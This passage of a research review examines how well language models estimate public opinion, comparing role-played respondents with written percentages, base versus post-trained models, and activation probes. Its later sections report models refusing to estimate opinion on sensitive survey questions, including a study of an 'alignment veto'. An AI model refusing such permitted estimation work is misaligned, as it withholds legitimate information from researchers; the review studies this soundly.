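combined = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

They choose the weight w so that the result stays close to the written percentages but usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities. Suppose a model writes 55% in favour and 45% opposed, while its token probabilities are 10% and 90%. With w at 0.2, the combined figures are 46% and 54%. "Opposed", the answer the model would pick, now has the larger share, and the figures still show a divided public.

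Across six models and three datasets, the combination raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%. Its average distance from the human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. That is about a sixth more error, though Liu and colleagues call the increase slight. The extra error may be acceptable to someone who wants to describe how a model will act in a simulation, but the combination doesn't help someone who wants to know what people think. In the example above, if the survey had found 55% in favour, the combination would have turned a correct estimate into one with the wrong majority.

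The combination did move Mongolia from second to tenth in OLMo's ranking. To check whether the new rankings made more sense, the researchers compared each country's score with how well the model answered questions about everyday life in that country. In 10 of 12 tests, the combined scores tracked this knowledge better than the written percentages did. But the tests covered only 11 countries, which did not include Mongolia.

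### Why simulated respondents agree too much

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) considers two explanations for this excessive agreement. One is that the training text overrepresents some opinions. The other is that training rewards a model for guessing a person's views correctly. If a share pᵢ of a group holds view i, and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, its chance of matching a random member is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This chance is highest when the model always gives the most common view, just as the best guess for a biased coin is always the likelier side.

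Skewed text is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should also distort the percentages that a model writes, which are much closer to survey results. The reward explanation fits better, but Li and colleagues apply it too broadly by treating training for accuracy and training for likelihood as the same thing. A base model learns by maximising likelihood, and its expected score, Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, is highest when each qᵢ equals pᵢ. Predicting text therefore doesn't reward a model for exaggerating the majority, but some kinds of post-training do. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that post-training makes the problem worse.

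When a simulation exaggerates the majority view in each group, the error can be hard to spot in the overall result. Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at rates of 60% and 20%, so overall support is 40%. If every persona gives its group's majority view, the simulated rates are 100% and 0%, and the total is 50%. The total is off by only 10 points, although the groups are off by 40 and 20. The error in the total is much larger if the groups' real rates are 60% and 70%, because simulated support is then 100% instead of 65%. Li and colleagues argue that a valid simulation must be accurate for both broad and narrow groups. GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models did not meet that requirement on 2020 election survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants.

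More recent models don't all err in the same way. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered questions about vaccines. The models received each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. Of these people, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% chose the neutral answer and 4% disagreed.

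| Model | Neutral answers (%) | Variance compared with the human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 0.91 |

All three models almost never gave an answer that a quarter of people had chosen, but only GPT-5.4-mini made the population much too uniform. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers varied more than the real ones, with 34% of its simulated people disagreeing that vaccines are safe. It was also almost perfectly consistent when Huang and Lee repeated a profile ten times, although the low temperature they used encourages consistency. A model can therefore give a fixed answer for each persona and still produce a population that is too divided, if it exaggerates the differences between personas.

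Party seems to be one such difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions were off by 1.62 steps on the five-step scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Meister and colleagues found a similar caricature in their book data. Models playing Democrats answered "very likely to read" about 25% of the time, while real Democrats did so 12% of the time. Adding real results for similar books to the prompt greatly reduced this error.

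Some narrowing is also unavoidable when a method gives one best guess per person. Huang and Lee fitted a simple statistical model to the same six traits, and its predictions had 71% of the variance of the real answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) avoids this by having each persona write percentages, which the researchers then average, so each persona describes many people instead of one.

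### Evidence from games and recent models

Describing also has an advantage outside opinion polls. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks that included economic games and personality questionnaires. Most general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were more accurate when they wrote out the distribution. For first moves in the games, with all choices converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average Wasserstein distance from the human choices was 8.9 for Claude Opus 5's written distributions and 26.7 for its simulated players.

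In one of these games, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. Nine general-purpose models from three companies were all the same distance from the human choices, 25.8, probably because they all offered the same amount every time.

Models that developers had trained on records of human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern. Centaur-70B ranked second among the models at simulating people and last at writing distributions. Its distance in the games was 16.9 when it simulated players and 32.3 when it described them. Answering and describing are therefore partly separate skills, and training can improve one while leaving the other poor. They still overlap, since the models' rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.51. Simulation can also be more accurate when the prompt contains real information about each individual. GPT-4.1 did better when it predicted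 each player's later moves from that player's earlier ones than when it wrote the distribution.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) shows that training can close much of the gap by changing how a model answers questions. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, to give answers at the rates stated in the prompt reduced its median excess error on GlobalOpinionQA questions from 0.26 to 0.03. The error fell less, from 0.31 to 0.11, in a version of the task without the stated rates.

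Even with newer models, using personas to predict opinion polls does not reliably improve on asking the model to estimate the results directly. When Bang and colleagues simulated a panel of sixteen people, the panel's answers were not consistently more accurate than direct estimates.

### Personas and the model's own view

The experiments above compare a model's population estimates with its role-play. None of them measured what the model would say if someone asked for its own view, and a model that answers as a Republican isn't giving its own view. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a third of its simulated people deny that vaccines are safe, though it would presumably tell a user that they are safe.

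These experiments bear on stance indirectly. If a model's percentages were only a tally of the answers it tends to give, any training that changed those answers would change the percentages too. The experiments rule this out for most of the models tested, but a model's stance could still bias both its answers and its percentages. Suppose 55% of a group favours the death penalty, and a model that opposes it plays 95 of 100 members as opponents but estimates that 40% are in favour. The estimate would be much closer to the true figure than the role-played answers, but still 15 points too low.

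The values a developer trains into a model might also affect its role-played answers more than its estimates of percentages. Li and colleagues point out that safeguards can keep chatbots from voicing opinions that many people hold. One answer to their immigration question was to make all unauthorised immigrants felons and send them back to their home countries. A model trained to avoid harsh statements about immigrants might avoid that answer in every persona, yet correctly report how many Republicans choose it. Its simulated respondents would then be wrong partly because of safety tuning, as well as because the model favours the most common answer.

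A researcher could tell these causes apart by also asking the model "What do you think?" and looking at groups in which the model's own view is unpopular. If the model were just favouring the most common answer, its own view would be even rarer among its personas than in the real group. If its own view were affecting the role-play, that view would be more common among the personas than in the real group.

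## The same models tested before and after post-training

When GPT-4o played survey respondents, it gave most of them one fixed answer, but it could write much more accurate percentages for the same questions. Jang and colleagues attribute the fixed answers to post-training. To check this, researchers need to compare an assistant with the base model it was made from, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base versions of their leading models. The evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, many of them small.

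Suppose a base model picks "favour" in 55% of its answers about the death penalty and, when asked, estimates public support at 52%. After post-training, it picks "oppose" every time. If its estimate is still 52%, post-training has narrowed its answers without changing its knowledge of public opinion. If its estimate falls to 30%, post-training has made the estimate less accurate as well. The early before-and-after studies measured only how much the answers varied.

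### Narrower answers

The concern dates from 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues reported that OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003 assigned a 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden. The model also put more than 99% on a single answer to most other survey questions. To test whether its answers were unusual or just lacked variety, they compared them with an exaggerated version of each political group, in which the group's most common answer took a much larger share. The model's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. Not every feedback-trained model changed so much. One from AI21 Labs scored 0.780 with conservatives and 0.788 with liberals, compared with 0.800 and 0.786 for what was apparently its base model.

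In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that the techniques developers use to align models with human values can make the models' answers less representative of the range of opinion among internet users. They reasoned that post-training, unlike next-token training, doesn't reward a model for matching how often people write each reply.

To test the hypothesis, Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In all three countries, every post-trained model was further from people's answers than its base model was. For Americans, the Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The size of the rise depended on the training recipe. The first LLaMA model had a distance of 0.38, and two post-trained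 versions of it, Alpaca and Tulu, had distances of 0.41 and 0.52. The only exception was on a personality questionnaire, where OpenAI's post-trained model was closer to people's answers than its supposed base model (0.44 against 0.60), but the researchers could not confirm that one was built from the other.

A model can also cover more views in each answer while varying less from one answer to the next. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake and colleagues (2024) asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 a set of contested yes/no questions, five times each. The base model mostly argued for one side. The chat version presented both sides much more often, and its five answers were more alike. Variety had therefore fallen by a count of positions, but a reader would have learned more about the dispute from any single answer. They didn't ask how many people take each side.

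Jang and colleagues looked at where in post-training the narrowing happens. They used artificial tasks like the 70/30 choice described earlier, in which the prompt states the distribution. OLMo 2's developer has released the model at every stage of its training, and its average distance from the stated distributions grew each time:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from the stated distribution |
|---|---|
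| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

They also varied the strength of post-training. They subtracted the base model's parameters from those of its post-trained version, then added different multiples of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times as much. Over the same range, the probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

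More training doesn't by itself narrow a model's choices. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the assistant version and trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions and answers. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the assistant version. The narrowing doesn't require reinforcement learning either, because Mistral 7B's distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 and its developer describes only supervised fine-tuning. The base models weren't reliable, however. All three that Jang and colleagues tested did badly when the prompt gave five options unequal shares.

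Because the prompt contained the right distribution, these results can't show whether post-training changes what a model knows about public opinion.

### Direct estimates before and after

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both abilities in three open models before and after post-training, using 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about the economy. In one task, the models played interviewees who answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. In the other task, the models wrote a percentage for each option. The researchers compared the results with the answers of the whole sample and of six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey.

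| Model | Simulated respondents, before | Simulated respondents, after | Written percentages, before | Written percentages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

After post-training, all three models' simulated respondents were much further from the survey than a uniform guess, which had an error of 0.271, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. Yet two of the three models wrote more accurate percentages than before. Their improvements of 0.023 and 0.038 are modest for a set of 59 questions, but we would expect accuracy to fall if post-training had erased these models' knowledge of public opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had an error of 0.142, about half that of a uniform guess.

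The result for OLMo 3 7B is worrying even though the rise from 0.278 to 0.285 is small. Its written percentages were slightly worse than a uniform guess before and after post-training, so that measure could not reveal a loss of information. But the base version beat a uniform guess when it simulated respondents, so it had some information about opinion. After post-training, neither method beat a uniform guess. Post-training may have destroyed the information in this small model or made it inaccessible to both methods.

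Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the two abilities diverged because a post-trained model plays a single character, a helpful assistant. In their account, a model asked to answer as a Republican gives an assistant's impression of one, which allows less variety. When asked for percentages, it treats the request as a factual question and uses what it has read. The researchers also note a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes a model's output less varied.

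Post-training also pushed the simulated groups further apart. On average, the distance between two groups' simulated answers was about 0.7 times the distance between their real answers for the base models, and 2.0 to 2.2 times for the post-trained models. The post-trained models were worse at ranking the pairs of groups from most alike to most different, although the decline was tiny for OLMo 3 32B.

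Fixed answers probably explain much of this exaggeration. If every persona gives its group's majority view, a gap between 55% and 45% support becomes one between 100% and 0%. The ratios come from simulated respondents, so they don't show that a post-trained model would also overstate the gap if asked for percentages.

Another study found much larger losses of accuracy in the percentages a model wrote. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, had OLMo 2 7B estimate survey results at each stage of its post-training. They scored the estimates with Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, multiplied by 100, where higher is better.

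| Survey | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| OpinionQA | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| World Values Survey | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |

The Wellcome Global Monitor is an international survey about science and health. For that survey and OpinionQA, the models' estimates worsened mostly during supervised fine-tuning, while their estimates for the World Values Survey improved. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that the post-training data fitted some populations better than others.

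The base model may also have known very little and given each answer a nearly equal percentage, which scores well on this scale. After the same study fitted a statistical correction to each model's percentages, many models had exactly the same score, such as 80.3 on the World Values Survey. This would happen if the correction ignored the models' percentages and gave every answer an equal share. By the same reasoning, equal shares would score about 82 on the Wellcome survey and 88 on OpinionQA. The base model scored 82.2 and 82.1 on those two surveys, which it could have done without knowing what people believe. Post-training may then have led it to write more definite percentages, which were often wrong.

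The corrected scores support this reading, since they hardly differ between stages. On the Wellcome survey, the base model scored 83.9 after correction and the final model 85.1. But all these scores come from about a tenth of the study's 92 questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced the whole pattern. Whatever the reason, a user of the final model would have received worse percentages on two of the three surveys.

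### Questions that divide people

SimBench gives the broadest comparison. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on it, including 13 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which was post-trained to follow requests. They grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and calculated how much tuning changed the score in each group.

Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement increased (r = −0.94). It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly that of a 50/30/15/5 split, and above that, tuning lowered the score.

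Hu and colleagues then divided the average effect of tuning, a gain of 4.72 points, into two parts. Tuned models spread their answers less evenly, which lowered their scores by 1.74 points. The researchers attribute the rest of the effect, a gain of 6.46 points, to better instruction-following.

They attribute the loss to reinforcement learning, which, unlike next-token training, lets a model concentrate on one highly rated reply. This explains why a tuned model keeps giving the same opinion. It explains lopsided percentages less well, because a model that concentrates on one list of percentages could write 50/50 every time.

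A bigger problem is that the researchers questioned the two versions differently, using token probabilities for the base models and written percentages for the tuned ones. This was sensible because written percentages were clearly more accurate for tuned models, and the comparison is fair for someone choosing the better tool. But the change of method could account for much of the 6.46-point gain. It could also produce the pattern of gains and losses, because base models' token probabilities are often nearly flat.

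Suppose a base model gives each of the four answers 25% on every question, which puts it an average of 0.40 away from the human answers. Suppose the tuned model's written percentages are always 0.20 away.

| Human answers (%) | Normalised entropy | Base model's score | Tuned model's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/5/3/2 | 0.31 | −62.5 | 50 | +112.5 |
| 30/25/25/20 | 0.99 | 87.5 | 50 | −37.5 |

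Tuning seems to help on the first question and hurt on the second, even though the base model in this example has no information about either. The real base models had some, and the best of them scored 15.9 overall. Even so, a worse score on divided questions after tuning is weak evidence that tuning removed knowledge about them.

Tuning doesn't always make a model less accurate on questions that divide people. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on records of psychology experiments, scored 8.5, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Both did better than the base model, but Centaur's advantage came from keeping the base model's accuracy where people disagree.

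Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, might be especially harmful here, because it rewards a model for finding the one right answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models estimate what share of annotators (people who label texts for researchers) would apply a label such as "hateful". They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models that shared the same base, across 50 combinations of model size, dataset and prompt.

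This compares two kinds of post-training and does not test the base models. Most of the reasoning models learned by imitating R1's answers and did not go through the reinforcement learning that R1 did. The reasoning models gave the closer estimate in 62% of the comparisons on randomly chosen texts, but in only 18% on texts that strongly divided the annotators, with between a third and a half of them in the minority.

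The harm looks smaller in points than in win rates. The table shows the average error on the divided texts, across the five datasets.

| Prompt | Chat models answering at once | Chat models told to reason first | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example texts | 26 points | 21 points | 25 points |
| Five example texts | 24 points | 24 points | 26 points |

The chat models did best when they reasoned before answering, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. None of the models did well on these texts. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points.

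Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people's backgrounds differ. Both models had the same prompt, which mentioned the guidelines and the differences in background. R1 may therefore have had the relevant knowledge about people and failed to use it.

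Both studies also pick out divided questions by looking at the human answers, which favours models whose estimates stay near 50%. Suppose a model estimates 80% support for each of 100 texts, and real support averages 80%, so its estimates are calibrated. If a researcher keeps only the texts where support was below 67%, the model will look far too confident on every one of them, and a model that always estimates 50% may look better. Choosing the questions by subject, before seeing the results, would be fairer. Users who ask about abortion already know that it is divisive, so predicting near-agreement on such subjects can fairly be counted against a model.

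### Lost or only hidden

When accuracy really falls, the model may have lost the information, or a new habit may keep the model from using it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) reports a relevant experiment, although it concerns viewpoints rather than percentages. The experiment used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to give answers from one end only, and tested them throughout training.

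The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question when the prompt named no viewpoint. With more training, they stopped choosing the other side even when instructed to choose it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The effect was larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker, and it carried over to subjects left out of the training.

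To test whether the models were unable or unwilling to take the other side, the researchers described a viewpoint and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. Performance on this recognition task fell at a similar rate, to near zero for Llama 3.1. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the models failed mostly because they couldn't identify the right answer, and to a small extent because they refused to follow the instruction.

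However, a question counted as recognised only if the model matched both viewpoints to the right answers, and a model that could only guess would still do that about a quarter of the time. To score near zero, a model has to name the same answer whichever viewpoint the prompt describes. This looks more like a habit of choosing the trained answer than lost knowledge. In support of this, some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

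The researchers then gave the fully trained versions of Llama 3.1 a small amount of extra training on recognition questions alone. On new questions, both recognition and the ability to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models still mostly gave their trained view by default. This recovery suggests that the earlier training had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the prompts that told the model to take a side, so similar wording may explain part of the recovery.

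A model can therefore regain its understanding of the opposing view while keeping a one-sided stance. Estimating what a population believes also requires knowing how many people hold each view, which this experiment didn't test. A model that gives its trained answer to almost any question might overestimate how many people would choose that answer.

### Why the results differ

The results depend most on the task. When a model has to vary its answers as a population would, post-training makes it worse in almost every comparison. When it has to write percentages, the results are mixed, and model size probably explains part of the difference. The two clear improvements were in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the clear losses were in a model with 7 billion. In SimBench, too, tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions, while smaller ones often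 did worse. Post-training raised Qwen2.5 72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6, while the tuned OLMo 2 7B scored −21.4, far below a uniform guess.

Larger models may have more knowledge for post-training to bring out. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on a test of advanced mathematics.

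The findings still conflict on questions that divide people. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked both versions of each model for percentages but didn't report separate results for these questions. Hu and colleagues did separate them, but changed how they asked. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask both versions of a large model for percentages on subjects chosen in advance as divisive. For now, there is strong evidence that post-training narrows large models' answers but only weak evidence that it damages their knowledge of disagreement.

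### Safety tuning

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of safety tuning. A base model and its assistant version differ by everything the developer did in between, which can include training in mathematics, programming and conversation as well as in when to refuse. Comparing the stages of OLMo 2 doesn't solve this problem, because each stage is a training method and safety examples can appear in more than one. Each stage also builds on the previous ones, so Jang and colleagues caution that their results show where the damage accumulates, not how much each method would cause by itself.

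Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can apparently do harm too. OLMo 2's last stage uses such tasks, and the scores for its written percentages fell by 2.5 to 4.1 points after it on all three surveys that Kambhatla and colleagues used. Ni and colleagues' results give reason to suspect the same.

In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may keep models from representing views that it discourages. But these models had already been post-trained, so the results can't show that post-training caused the errors. The explanation also doesn't easily fit GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which developers presumably don't encourage either.

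Researchers could test the effect of safety tuning directly by post-training one base model twice, once with the usual safety examples and once with the same number of harmless examples instead. They would then ask both versions for percentages on the same questions, including some unrelated to safety. If the first version did worse than the second only on sensitive subjects, safety tuning would be the likely cause.

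## What internal activations show, including when models refuse

A refusal looks the same whether a model has a good estimate of public opinion or none at all. When Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate how many voters liked Kamala Harris, its reply didn't show whether it had an estimate. Knowledge is suppressed if a model has information that would improve its answer but the answer doesn't reflect it, and missing if the model never had the information or has lost it. Extra training can help distinguish suppressed from missing knowledge, as it did with Llama 3.1, but it may also teach the model something new. Some researchers instead leave the model unchanged and examine the numbers it computes before it replies.

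### What a probe can show

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A final step, the unembedding, turns the last layer's list into a score for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a label from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher gives the model many inputs with known labels, records the activations, and fits the formula to predict the labels. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, then trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The most accurate probes mostly used activations from the middle layers.

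A probe for survey answers predicts several shares at once:

share of answer k = e^(θₖ·x) ÷ Σ e^(θⱼ·x)

Here x is the list of activations, and θₖ·x is a weighted sum of them, with a separate set of weights for each answer. The researcher adjusts these weights, but not the model's own parameters, until the predicted shares are as close as possible to real survey results.

A probe trained on survey results may learn the answers from the survey rather than from the model. Suppose the activations show only that a question is about abortion, and that people in the training surveys usually split 60/40 on abortion. The probe can learn to predict 60/40 whenever it detects that subject, even though the activations contain no information about the split. Testing the probe on new questions rules out simple memorisation but not this problem, because the new questions may be about subjects covered in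 the training surveys.

A probe is more convincing if it also works on something quite different from its training data. Without further training, Kim and colleagues' probes predicted the political slant of news outlets that the models were imitating. This is good evidence that the models represent left and right internally, but not that they know how many people are on each side.

### Survey answers from 22 groups

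In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes to predict how 22 US demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes' predictions matched the human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' next-token outputs did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning the models on survey data and took almost 300 times less computation. Jahanparast and colleagues conclude that the models know far more about opinions than their outputs reveal.

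The comparison favours the probes for two reasons. First, the outputs were token probabilities, which are usually a much worse guide to what a model knows than the percentages it writes when asked. Second, PaperNotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a web summary of the study, gives the measure as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises overconfidence severely. If people split 60/40 and a model's token probabilities are 95/5, the divergence is 0.56. An even split, which takes no knowledge, reduces it to 0.02, a 96% improvement. A probe could therefore do much better than the outputs just by learning that people rarely agree so strongly.

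The probes became accurate quickly in the middle layers. This is consistent with the model inferring a group's views in those layers, but it would also happen if the probes were detecting only the subject of each question, which the model also has to identify.

Jahanparast and colleagues trace the loss to the unembedding, the step that turns activations into words. PaperNotes describes a test in which they retrained only this step on survey answers and recovered most of the difference. But like a probe, the unembedding computes a weighted sum of the last layer's activations for each answer, so retraining it on survey results is nearly the same experiment as training another probe. It can't show whether the number came from the model or from the survey. The loss also isn't necessarily a fault, since a token probability isn't meant to measure how many people would give that answer.

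They also found internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the models' answers towards or away from those groups' views. So the models' information about groups affects what they write, regardless of what the probes learned from the survey.

### A baseline that ignores the group

A follow-up study, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), tested how much a probe adds to the survey data it learns from. The study used Mistral 7B and 169 groups that combine two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The probe predicted each group's answers after training on the other groups.

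For groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.300 for the model's answers and 0.211 for the probe. Evening out the model's token probabilities reduced its error only to 0.298, so overconfidence doesn't explain the probe's advantage here. Across all six pairs of traits, the probe's error was 22% to 30% lower than the model's.

Robbani then predicted a group's answers to a question without using activations, by averaging the other groups' real answers to it. The error was 0.133, far below the probe's. The probe was presumably trained on those same answers, so its success may come more from them than from anything in the model.

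The probe also couldn't tell the groups apart. For each question, Robbani ranked the groups by their predicted answers and compared that ranking with the real one. The average correlation was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the probe and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's own answers. A perfect method would have reached at least 0.81, given the noise in the survey. The probe did better than the model's own answers only at predicting how people in general answer a question.

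The earlier study's test was harder in one respect. Its test questions were held out of the training data, according to PaperNotes, so its probes couldn't simply average other groups' answers to the same question. But most large groups answer most questions in broadly similar ways, so those probes could also have gained a lot from predicting the general public's answers.

Robbani has better evidence from a comparison that doesn't involve training a probe. It tests whether two groups that give similar answers across hundreds of questions also have similar activations in the model. For some pairs of traits the correlation was as high as 0.63, after a correction for picking the best of 1,089 places in the model. For groups defined by race and religion it was only 0.21 to 0.32. Some of the similarity in activations comes from the wording of the group labels, since "30–49" resembles "18–29" more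 than it resembles "65+". With the effect of wording removed, a single well-chosen part of the model still gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six pairs of traits.

Mistral's activations therefore roughly encode which groups think alike, but this information barely affects its answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error, and by 3.9% in the instruction-tuned version. As in Jahanparast and colleagues' study, these predictions were token probabilities for answers given in a role. The information might have more effect if the model were asked for percentages.

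### Voters in six countries

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) trained probes for each political party on its positions in voting-advice questionnaires, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, without using survey answers or data on how people voted. They used the probes to find components inside the model associated with each party, then measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those components. They did this for seven models and national elections in six countries, and compared the results with election surveys.

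The internal readings were often closer to the surveys than the models' token probabilities were. They helped most with the age, education and employment of voters in the United States and the United Kingdom. They did less well with those traits in New Zealand, with political orientation in the Netherlands and with views on immigration in Germany. Models that received the same extra data about the parties in the prompt often still did worse than the internal readings, so the data alone doesn't explain the gains.

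Some of the success may come from how Ball and colleagues sampled their imaginary voters, who matched the survey's proportions of young, old and unemployed people. If the internal reading barely differed from one voter to the next, it would tend to give every party an electorate that looks like the whole country. That is a decent guess for most large parties, and it requires no knowledge of who votes for them. The researchers checked their probes against probes with shuffled labels and random weights, which shows that the probes recognise parties but doesn't test this explanation.

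The comparison between base and post-trained models is more relevant to safety tuning. In most countries, the internal readings beat the token probabilities more often after post-training than before. Ball and colleagues infer that alignment moves the outputs away from real survey results. This fits the narrowing of answers seen in other studies, and we would expect it if post-training changed how models answer but left some of their knowledge in place. But the internal readings can win more often because the outputs got worse, even if the readings didn't improve or got slightly worse themselves.

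It is also hard to know in advance when to trust the internal reading. Ball and colleagues suggest using it when the model's output probabilities are spread widely across the answers. But the regression behind this suggestion focused on cases where the internal reading had already proved more accurate, and a forecaster wouldn't know which cases those were.

### A forced choice at the moment of refusal

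None of these studies looked at refusals. The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026), which compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. It classed 29 of them as sensitive because they concern subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. It classed 47 as benign and the rest as in between.

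Each question had three versions: one mentioned no nationality, one told the model to imagine being, say, Egyptian, and one asked how an average Egyptian would respond. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to every possible first token of its reply. Suppose a question has four numbered answers, and the model gives 95% to "I", the start of "I cannot answer that", and 2%, 1%, 1.5% and 0.5% to the numbers 1 to 4. The researchers keep only the four numbers' probabilities and divide each by their total, 5%, which gives 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. The average answer, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.1. If the survey average is 2.4, the error is 0.3 on a scale that spans 3 points, and the accuracy is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.90.

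On the sensitive questions, the forced choices averaged 0.718 accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", by which they mean that the model has already formed an accurate picture of opinion but safety training stops it from expressing that picture.

The training stages of OLMo 3 32B seem to support them. These are the results when the model played a citizen of each country:

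| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, refusals almost quadrupled and the remaining answers became more accurate. The base model failed to answer a fifth of the questions, probably because base models often don't follow instructions, so unanswered questions increased less over post-training as a whole.

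Steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was answering fewer and fewer questions. For example, a model might answer ten questions, five with an accuracy of 0.80 and five with 0.50, for an average of 0.65. If further training lowers each accuracy by 0.05 and makes the model refuse three of the harder questions, its average on the remaining seven is 0.66, even though its accuracy fell on every question. Zahraei and colleagues ruled this out for part of the training of the smaller OLMo 3 7B. On questions that all four of its versions answered, accuracy rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference optimisation. The forced choices are the main evidence about the questions that the models came to refuse.

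### How well the gap holds up

The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and neither score is impressive, because always choosing the middle of the scale scores at least 0.5, and 0.83 on a four-point question with an average answer of 3. Total variation distance shows more clearly that any suppressed picture of opinion would be inaccurate. It was 0.459 for the forced choices and 0.504 for the free answers, so even at the moment of refusal, nearly half the respondents would have had to change their answers to match the model.

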